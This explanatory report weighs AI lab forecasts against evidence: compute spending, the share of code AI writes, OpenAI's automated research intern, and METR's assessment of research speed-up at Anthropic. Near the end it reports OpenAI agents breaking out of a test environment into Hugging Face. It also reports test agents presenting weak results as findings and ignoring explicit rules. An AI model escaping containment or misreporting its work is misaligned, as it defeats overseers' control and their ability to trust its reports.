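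A training run and a cluster are different purchases, because a cluster works for years and on many models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its share offering, allows a partial check of the first. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) took these figures from it:

| Anthropic's spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
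|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Anthropic's entire compute bill for the first half of 2026 was less than $10 billion, so it did not spend that much on one model in that period. It could still do so over a longer period, and a richer competitor may already have done so.

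On current plans, no single data centre will reach $100 billion in capital cost by 2027. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, would cost about $86 billion when it is complete in 2028. However, Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic has contracted for roughly $800 billion of future computing capacity.

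### Why spending does not show the size of a training run

The same computing can cost very different amounts depending on whether a lab owns or rents the chips. If an owner spreads the $38 billion over four years, a three-month run on a gigawatt of chips costs about $2.4 billion before electricity. Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, puts Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1 at $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, three months on a gigawatt would cost about $11 billion. A lab could therefore move up Amodei's ladder by renting when prices are high, without using more computing.

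Total spending also covers far more than one training run. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose the split. Experiments, customer requests and several models in training may share the same chips.

A lab's training runs can shrink while its spending grows, as OpenAI's last two major models before 2026 show. Epoch's estimates, as copied in *Power & grid demand*, put training compute at 10^26.6 operations for GPT-4.5 and 10^25.8 for GPT-5, which was released six months later. By these estimates, GPT-5 used about a sixth of the compute, even though OpenAI was adding chips as fast as it could.

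There is almost no evidence for 2026. The same list of the largest known runs, copied in mid-2026, includes no 2026 flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Its largest entry is still Grok 4, from 2025, at 10^26.7 FLOP.

The data centres set only an upper limit on the size of training runs. Abilene can perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second at 8-bit precision. If OpenAI used the whole site for 100 days at 40% efficiency, the run would total about 7 × 10²⁷ operations, about 17 times as many as GPT-4.5's training used. The site could repeat GPT-5's training in a day. No public estimate shows that OpenAI has done a run much larger than GPT-4.5's.

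### Which inputs arrived on time

| Promise | Deadline | What existed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: "well over 1 million GPUs" | End of 2025 | About 980,000 H100-equivalents at four sites, partly shared | Not gradable |
| Musk: 1.5 gigawatts at Colossus 2 | April 2026 | 490 megawatts of IT power | Partly met |
| OpenAI: hundreds of thousands of GPUs for automated research | September 2026 | About 300,000 at Abilene | Met, if installed chips count |
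| Zuckerberg: one gigawatt at Prometheus | End of 2026 | An estimated 676 megawatts of IT power in late November | Open, probably partly met |
| Amodei: possibly over $10 billion to train one model | End of 2026 | No public figure for any single run | Not gradable |
| Anthropic: five gigawatts to train one model | 2027 | 1.25 gigawatts of IT power at the largest site | Open |

Construction delays of a few months have little effect on the dates forecast for AI capabilities. According to Epoch, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a six-month delay reduces the available computing power by a factor of about 1.8, which is small next to the uncertainty about how much a human-level system needs. Late data centres would therefore be a weak explanation if the forecasts for 2026 fail.

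The growth rate matters more. In the previous section's worked example, compute grows fivefold a year. If training runs grow only as fast as the largest site, each tenfold increase in effective compute takes 12 months instead of 10.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is the most vulnerable to a shortage of power, because the company made its five-gigawatt projection in the same submission. A lab could link several sites for one training run, but even Fairwater in 2028 will have less than half of the five gigawatts. The forecast is too early if powerful AI needs a run of that size, though Anthropic never said it does.

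Amodei has said he buys less compute than his fastest forecasts would justify, partly because building and reserving data centres takes one to two years. Anthropic therefore had to order most of its compute for early 2027 before it knew how 2026 would go. In February 2026 he said that if revenue kept growing tenfold a year, the company could in theory commit about $1 trillion. But "I can't buy $1 trillion a year of compute in 2027," he said, because revenue of even $800 billion would then bankrupt the company (Fortune, 2026). If growth is fast, this caution can leave Anthropic short of compute. According to its filing, customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute, so it has to divide the same chips between training and paying customers.

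## AI that writes nearly all code

Writing software is the first job in the chain that a lab leader put a short deadline on. The labs can check progress internally because they employ programmers and record every change those programmers make. Amodei has made two forecasts, first about how much code AI would write and later about how much of a software engineer's job it would do.

Amodei made the first on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", or by 10 September 2025 at the latest, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Asked about jobs, he said programmers would still decide what an app should do, how it should work with other people's code and whether the design was secure. He expected AI to take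 over these "little islands" eventually.

### Ninety percent of whose code

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but he was talking about programming in general, so the natural reading is all professional software. On that reading, he was badly wrong. In January 2026, four months after the deadline, Fortune (2026) put the AI-written share at 20% to 40% in most businesses other than Anthropic. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers, and they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their work in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). That count is generous because it includes code that people wrote with AI's help.

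The industry had still not reached the predicted share a year after the deadline. In August 2026 the outsourcing company BairesDev surveyed 705 developers in more than 60 countries, and 42% of them used AI for at least half of their code, up from 12% a year earlier, Inc. Russia reported. Even if those 42% used AI for every line and everyone else used it for just under half, the average developer's share would be only about 71%. AI's share of all lines written could be higher, because heavy AI users produce more lines, but nobody has measured it for the whole industry.

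Google, itself an AI developer, was also below 90%. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved. The figure had been 50% the previous autumn, around the time Amodei's deadline passed.

In autumn 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Several news outlets reported only the first answer.

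Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looked into the claim about seven months after the original forecast. He relied on Amodei's public statements and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he wrote that he thought AI had written around 90% of merged lines (those added to the shared code base) on a minority of teams, but more like 50% across the company. If all useful code counts, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away, he thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

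Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, largely supports him. Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, the company's leaders had included scripts and experimental code when they estimated "90% or more", so they and the sceptics had been counting different things. If the merged share was only somewhere above 80% in May 2026, it is hard to believe it had already reached 90% the previous September.

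The 80% figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic cannot always tell which lines came from Claude and the remaining 20% includes code that other programs generated automatically. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's share-offering documents give a newer figure, with Claude writing more than 90% of the contributions to its code base in September 2026. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The company also warns investors that no third party has verified several of its internal metrics.

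| Whose code | Period | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged lines |
| Anthropic | Autumn 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines, Greenblatt's estimate |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Sonar's respondents | 2025 | 42% | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted, by their own estimate |
| Most other businesses | January 2026 | 20% to 40% | Not defined |
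| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions", not defined |

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true, "at least at some places", including Anthropic. This is right only on the loosest count. Greenblatt was more troubled by the refusal to admit a miss than by the miss itself, since Anthropic wants the public to trust what it says about the state of AI. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would write 90% of Anthropic's code, on a reasonable definition, 9 to 15 months after the forecast. The first official figure above 90% is for the eighteenth month, so his prediction may also have been slightly early.

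| Reading of the March 2025 forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of all professional code | September 2025 | Missed, and still missed a year later |
| 90% of the lines merged at Anthropic | September 2025 | Missed, by up to a year |
| 90% of all code at Anthropic, throwaway scripts included | September 2025 | Not gradable: plausible, but nobody published a count |
| Essentially all code, in the industry or at Anthropic | March 2026 | Not gradable because of "may", but it had not happened |

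AI Forecast Ledger also grades the 90% forecast as missed. Some engineers, however, did have AI write all of their code. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that by late January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than two months.

### Why the share of lines says little about output

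Patel's basic objection to Amodei was that compilers already write all the lines of software. A compiler translates what a programmer types into instructions a computer can run. Compilers made programmers more productive, but the fact that they produce 100% of those instructions doesn't show how much more. Amodei agreed and called his own 90% "a very weak criterion".

Some arithmetic on Anthropic's figures shows how weak. Let T be the number of lines per engineer compared with 2024, when people wrote nearly everything, and let s be Claude's share. The lines that don't come from Claude are then:

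lines from other sources = T × (1 − s)

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote a little over 80% of it. The rest could be up to 1.6 times (8 × 0.2) the 2024 daily total, so each engineer may have merged more code that Claude didn't write than in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none. This doesn't show that people type more than they used to, because some of the rest is automatically generated and engineers like Cherny have stopped typing altogether. But AI's share can reach 80% without anyone typing less, if AI adds four lines for each line a person writes. With nine lines, its share would be 90%.

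The productivity gain depends largely on the value of the added code. Greenblatt guessed that engineers with 90% AI-written code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. A reader replying to his post expected at least a fourfold gain, arguing that engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so the extra code should be about as good as the old code.

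Both views have some merit. Anthropic says that staff use Claude for work that would otherwise not have been done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were worth having, but the company had long judged that they weren't worth four years of an engineer's time.

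Anthropic employees' estimates of their productivity gains have stayed well below the growth in lines of code. In autumn 2025, when AI probably wrote most of Anthropic's merged code, employees reported that Claude made them 20% to 40% faster, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. By March 2026 the median member of Anthropic's research teams estimated a fourfold gain in output, but the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It calls the eightfold rise in lines "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

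In the third quarter of 2026, the average volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, Business Standard reports. That is more than five times the spring figure, though the two don't measure quite the same thing. The spring figure is for a typical engineer, while the later one is an average, which a few people running large numbers of agents could pull up. Even allowing for that difference, it is very hard to believe that useful work per engineer rose 45-fold. The extra code also costs money. At the prices customers pay, the value of Claude's use inside the company rose more than 250-fold between January and September, and in April it passed monthly staff costs, excluding shares.

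### What happens between the code and the product

Measuring what companies ship is better than counting lines of code, but it is harder to do from inside one lab. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes, task tickets and calendar entries. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the paper compares changes in work at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet done so. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect every firm, but it cannot fully rule out that firms adopted the tools just when they were about to speed up anyway.

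Both simple coding assistants and agents made developers more productive at coding, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output or employment. Code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it is added, limited the gains from agents. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Two other studies from 2026 measured output at different stages of development. A July study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that pull requests ran at 2.09 times baseline. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to add to a project. It is closer to a finished product than a line of code is, but reviewers can reject it, and a developer can split one piece of work into several. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and releases by 30%. The first figure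 is a maximum, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but most of the additional activity doesn't seem to have gone into additional releases.

Anthropic has run into the same problem. It describes human code review as a new bottleneck, and cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction p of the work becomes k times faster, then:

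overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code, a fifth reviewing other people's code and the rest on other work. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the whole job goes about 1.8 times faster (1 / 0.55). If the extra code also doubles the time spent on review, the job goes only about 1.3 times faster (1 / 0.75). These shares are invented, but they show why Greenblatt's guess of a less than twofold gain was compatible with AI writing nearly all the code.

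Surveys suggest that review has become a problem at many companies. Inc. Russia summarises a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, of 377 engineers and team leads in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% named review as the main obstacle to releasing software on time, while 38% said review had slowed since AI arrived and 25% said it had sped up. Only 26% were confident that they understood AI-written code as well as code written by a person. These are opinions from a small sample, but they are consistent with what Chen and Stratton found in the records.

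Companies can respond by having AI review the code too. In the same survey, 47% said their employers had agents check code that the same systems had written, which risks an agent missing its own mistake twice. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When the company tested it on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website and missed the rest. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs.

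### The whole job of a software engineer

Amodei's second forecast is about the job, and so it avoids most of the trouble with counting lines. At Davos in January 2026 he said that models might do "most, maybe all" of it within a year. He explained to Patel the following month how far this is from his earlier claim. He described a series of steps, each much harder than the one before:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
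2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of the tasks in software engineering, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all of the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Companies need 90% fewer software engineers.

Anthropic had reached the first step by September 2026, according to its own figures. The Davos forecast concerns the third and fourth. Amodei does not think the fifth follows directly from the fourth, because engineers could move on to managing AI systems, so Anthropic's hiring doesn't show whether the forecast came true. Its total staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to Infobae.

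He also told Patel that, barring disasters, he thought AI would manage end-to-end coding "in one or two years", meaning between February 2027 and February 2028. That is later than the period he gave at Davos, which ends on 20 January 2027. The two statements are compatible, because at Davos he was describing what might happen and with Patel he was describing what he expected. The later date is probably the better guide to what Amodei believed in early 2026.

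The most striking evidence in his favour is the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. The port came to 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is about 34 lines a minute around the clock, and nobody reads code at that speed, so the engineer must have supervised by setting the task, checking test results and deciding what to do when something failed.

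A port is also unusually well suited to AI. The old program already determines what the new one should do, so nobody has to find out what users want, and anyone can run both to see where they differ. Greenblatt had suggested that if Anthropic was right about powerful AI by early 2027, then around October or November 2026 AI would "usually" complete huge projects that are easy to check, such as rebuilding the Rust compiler from scratch in another language. The Bun port is similar but in some ways easier, because there was an original to translate, and one success doesn't show what usually happens.

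Ordinary engineering work is messier, and Anthropic has data on it from Claude Code sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates this would normally take two to three days.

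With a 76% success rate, Claude is still far from doing the job alone. If a week's work contained five such tasks, and failures were independent, Claude would finish about one week in four without correction (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25). Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and engineers chose which tasks to hand over, so the true rate across all their work may be lower. But the rate had been rising fast, and Anthropic has released stronger models since May, so it has probably kept rising.

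The work left to people has changed since March 2025, when Amodei said that programmers still had to specify the overall design. By June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers set the goal but no longer needed to specify the method, and that Claude wrote code roughly as well as they did. Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals, so engineers decide what to build, direct the agents and review the results. Outside the labs, people do considerably more. In LeadDev's survey, 82% of respondents said that staff still checked most or all AI-written code by hand.

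Anthropic badly wants to remove the remaining human work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop" as the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it does this. A company in that position will be tempted to announce success early, as Amodei did with the 90% figure.

As of early December 2026, the forecast window has about six weeks left. Taken literally, the forecast cannot be graded, because Amodei said only that models "might" get there. If we set aside the "might", the forecast is still open, and the verdict again depends on how it is read. Models may already do "most" of the work at Anthropic, if work is measured by the hours people used to spend on each task, and Amodei would have a fair case for saying so. They do not do most of it across the software industry, where fewer than half of the developers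 BairesDev surveyed used AI for even half of their code. "All" is very likely to be missed at Anthropic and across the industry. Anthropic told investors this autumn that its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, and Claude would have to take over both tasks by 20 January for "all" to come true.

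## OpenAI's automated research intern, due September 2026

Research comes after code in the chain, and OpenAI's automated research intern is the first promise about research to fall due. OpenAI defined the goal, collected the data and announced that it had succeeded, so the reliability of its claim depends on the figures behind it.

### How the definition changed

In the October 2025 livestream, Altman gave September 2026 as the date for "an intern-level AI research assistant" and March 2028 for "a legitimate AI researcher". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he called these goals the "core thrust" of the company's research programme. Pachocki cautioned that the dates could be wrong by a wide margin.

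These phrases leave out how long the intern's tasks would be and how often it would have to succeed. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, a summary of the livestream, adds that the intern would significantly speed up researchers' work by using huge amounts of computation, for which Altman promised hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Pachocki described the later system more precisely, as "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" (quoted in Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

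By March 2026, the description of the intern included the length of its tasks. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that an "autonomous AI research intern" would handle tasks that take a person a few days. OpenAI kept that length in its 6 September post but changed other parts of the description.

| When | The intern, due September 2026 | The researcher, due March 2028 |
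|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "An intern-level AI research assistant" | "A legitimate AI researcher" that delivers larger projects autonomously |
| March 2026 | An "autonomous" intern for tasks that take a person a few days | A full research system made up of many agents |
| September 2026 | Well-defined tasks "under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days | A system that advances AI research "under human supervision" |

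OpenAI's definition of the intern became stricter in one way and looser in two. The requirement of a few days is harder to meet than anything in the October wording, and it was public six months before OpenAI claimed success, so the company didn't invent it to fit its results. But the definition now says "under human direction" instead of "autonomous", and it no longer requires the intern to speed up research. OpenAI mentions faster research only as an impression that many of its staff share.

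These changes are defensible because human interns also work under direction on tasks that someone else has defined. The bigger weakness is that OpenAI's definition covers what a system "can" do without setting a success rate. A system that finished one in ten three-day tasks and a system that finished nine in ten would both qualify.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

Many of the figures in the September post measure how much OpenAI's researchers use AI. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 a day of inference (the computing needed to run a trained model) at the prices customers pay. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By OpenAI's count, agents across its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked.

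This only measures running time, though *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that it may sound like three additional researchers. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends it solving the problem. OpenAI also counts people who manage projects or build infrastructure as "researchers", so the figures describe a whole department, not only its scientists.

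OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mostly produced code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share.

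That share probably understates how much agents plan, because OpenAI measured it in tokens. An agent can recommend one experiment over another in a paragraph, but the code for that experiment may run to thousands of lines. An intern also does not need to set the department's priorities, so the small share matters more for the 2028 goal.

Changes in how OpenAI's researchers work are more persuasive, though less direct, evidence that the agents are useful. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Agents seem to have taken over some of the help that colleagues used to give. OpenAI also ran more experiments per active experimenter in August than in any month since January 2025, but its computing power had grown too, and the company doesn't separate the effect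 of the agents from that of the added computing power.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task researchers gave an agent, and to judge whether the agent succeeded. The company left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty.

Researchers still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the overall success rate at that length was more than twice the rate without help. An intervention might be a short clarification, which an intern could reasonably need, or a complete rescue.

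The longest tasks in the success rates that OpenAI highlights take four to eight hours, at most one working day, but its definition of an intern includes tasks of a few days. The figures therefore support the claim that agents can do well-defined research tasks, but they don't directly measure performance on multi-day tasks, the hardest part of the definition.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart as showing that agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that their 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and much the same in July alone.

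Benchmarks suggest a much longer horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam extrapolated from Epoch's capability index to estimate a horizon of about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the horizon he found inside the company.

Some of that gap may come from how people measure the length of a task. In a second article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam acknowledges that METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes the programmer four hours could then take the expert as little as 24 minutes, which is not far from 15. But by November Naam put the gap for OpenAI at 33-fold, which is too large for a tenfold difference in speed to explain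 alone.

Naam's 15 minutes is best understood as how long a researcher can leave an agent alone and be fairly confident of the result. Such a short limit is a serious problem for the idea he was arguing against, that AI will run a research programme by itself. It is less of a problem for the intern, because OpenAI's definition allows human direction and doesn't require 80% success.

### The November figures

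On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that better models may not explain all of the increase, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

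Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The figures below come from OpenAI and from a Russian summary of its report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
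| Writing code for systems that run and serve models | 25% |

Agents did best at watching and explaining, and worst at building things that other systems depend on. This can be true even though AI came to write most of the code at some labs over the preceding year, because an engineer can accept a lot of AI-written code and still have to step in before the whole task is finished.

The October figures also fit poorly with the five hours that Pachocki had claimed for the models of a year earlier. OpenAI's newer agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Pachocki gave no success rate, so the figures don't strictly contradict his claim, but they suggest that the task lengths he had in mind were a poor guide to everyday research.

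The two October rates also allow a rough guess about longer tasks. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), where p is the success rate. They were 0.85 for tasks of two to four hours and 0.54 for tasks twice as long, so doubling the length multiplied the odds by about 0.63. Three working days is 24 hours, or two doublings from six hours, the middle of the longer group:

odds ≈ 0.54 × 0.63² ≈ 0.21, which is a success rate of about 18%

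Two data points can't establish a curve, and longer tasks may differ in kind from shorter ones. But if the guess is roughly right, agents working alone finish some three-day tasks and fail at most of them. They would finish more with a person's help.

Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success. The median researcher's daily usage reached $2,400 in October, about four times the mid-August figure, and the 90th percentile reached $23,000. Infobae reported that agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI's earlier figure of 3.1 was per workday of human labour, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

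OpenAI also surveyed 101 people in its research organisation about how much they valued the agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, but the answers show strong preferences among people who use the agents every day.

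OpenAI measured research output by its models' scores on an internal version of Epoch's capability index. Those scores have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch measured a rise of 14 points a year across the industry's best models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% faster, but the periods and models differ, and OpenAI was also adding computing power. Estimating how much AI contributed to any speed-up requires internal data of the kind Anthropic has shown METR.

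### An outside test with unpublished questions

The best independent evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent, which could not look up the findings. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded what the agents wrote.

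Kirgis and colleagues preferred this to anonymous peer review, in which a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were run again.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, separate GPU credit, and full access to a virtual computer and the open web. Both ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had done best in trial runs. They completed all the engineering without human help. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the original authors rejected both without hesitation.

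The agents started with good ideas, close to those of the human researchers. But they tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic data sets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They asked AI reviewers for feedback through dozens of rounds of revision and never received an acceptance, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model credit unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

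The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. The choice of model seems to be a less serious limitation, because Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra in September.

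On balance, the experiment supports OpenAI's claim about the intern. Few supervisors would give an intern an open research question, leave for six days and expect a conference paper. A supervisor would choose the method, look at early results and say when an approach had failed, and the agents got those decisions wrong. They did complete the engineering, which supervisors would more readily leave to an intern. However, the agents also ignored explicit rules about how to divide their time and how long the paper could be, and an intern should be able to follow such rules.

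### Whether OpenAI met its goal

OpenAI probably met the goal by its own definition. Its agents carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, and the rough guess above suggests that they complete some tasks of a few days. The evidence for those longer tasks is still mostly the company's word. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that testing experimental tools used to take OpenAI's researchers several days and now takes one day, with people and agents working together.

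Before the deadline, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He could prefer the model even if it often failed. An agent that fails half the time but finishes in 20 minutes can be more useful than a student who succeeds after three days, because the researcher can run it again.

A stricter reading would require the intern to finish a well-defined three-day task alone more than half the time. By that standard, OpenAI missed its goal by a wide margin, since even in October agents succeeded less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. But human interns need help too, and without the same figures for them, nobody can say whether the stricter standard is fair.

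The fairest verdict is that OpenAI met the goal as Altman and Pachocki stated it. The success is weak, because "intern-level" was so loose a term that OpenAI could have defended the claim with considerably worse agents. The company deserves credit for publishing figures that let critics such as Naam dispute the claim.

### What the March 2028 goal adds

The automated AI researcher would have to handle much larger projects and exercise much more judgement. Project size can be compared with the trend in the length of tasks that agents complete. In March, agents completed 23% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so task length at roughly the same success rate more than doubled in seven months. If it doubles every seven months until March 2028, agents will finish about a third of tasks that take three to five working days. If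 it doubles twice as fast, they will finish about a third of tasks that take three to six weeks.

Either would be an extraordinary change, but neither would amount to reliable work on large projects. The trend may also overstate the agents' progress, because researchers may have learned to give them more suitable tasks. Horizons at higher success rates have grown more slowly. In his November article, Naam put OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and Google's at about nine minutes.

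Judgement is harder to extrapolate. Pretraining researchers on GPT-6 Astra attributed every core idea they named to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the same day as its November report, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. One person OpenAI interviewed had no confidence that humans would keep their advantage for long.

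Patel expects them to lose it soon. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. He thinks a tireless system can make a great deal of progress in both fields by trying things that people never got round to.

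He is probably right about part of the field. Agents have already beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models, where each attempt can be scored. Kirgis and colleagues reply that agents cannot work towards a good hypothesis this way, or learn when to abandon a bad one, because there is no score to guide them. OpenAI could therefore deliver an automated researcher that improves training methods on time, but miss the date for one that chooses which questions to study. Its wording for 2028, a system that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", could cover either.

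OpenAI might also miss the date on purpose. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then paused some training for two weeks. In August it restricted Astra further because of the model's hacking abilities, and the computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, so research as a whole slowed little. But OpenAI says that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it will slow or stop development if it cannot make its systems safe enough.

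If OpenAI claims success in March 2028, the argument over the intern could easily happen again. The company could avoid that by saying beforehand how large a project the system must complete, how often it must succeed and how much help it may have. When OpenAI described the automated researcher in September, it specified none of this except that people will supervise the system.

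## How far AI has sped up research at Anthropic

An agent that does a few days of research under direction saves its supervisor time, but powerful AI can arrive by the earliest predicted dates only if AI speeds up AI development as a whole. For most of 2026, the public had little evidence beyond the labs' own word on whether this was happening.

The outside research group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the increase to AI, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication.

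### What METR saw and what it could publish

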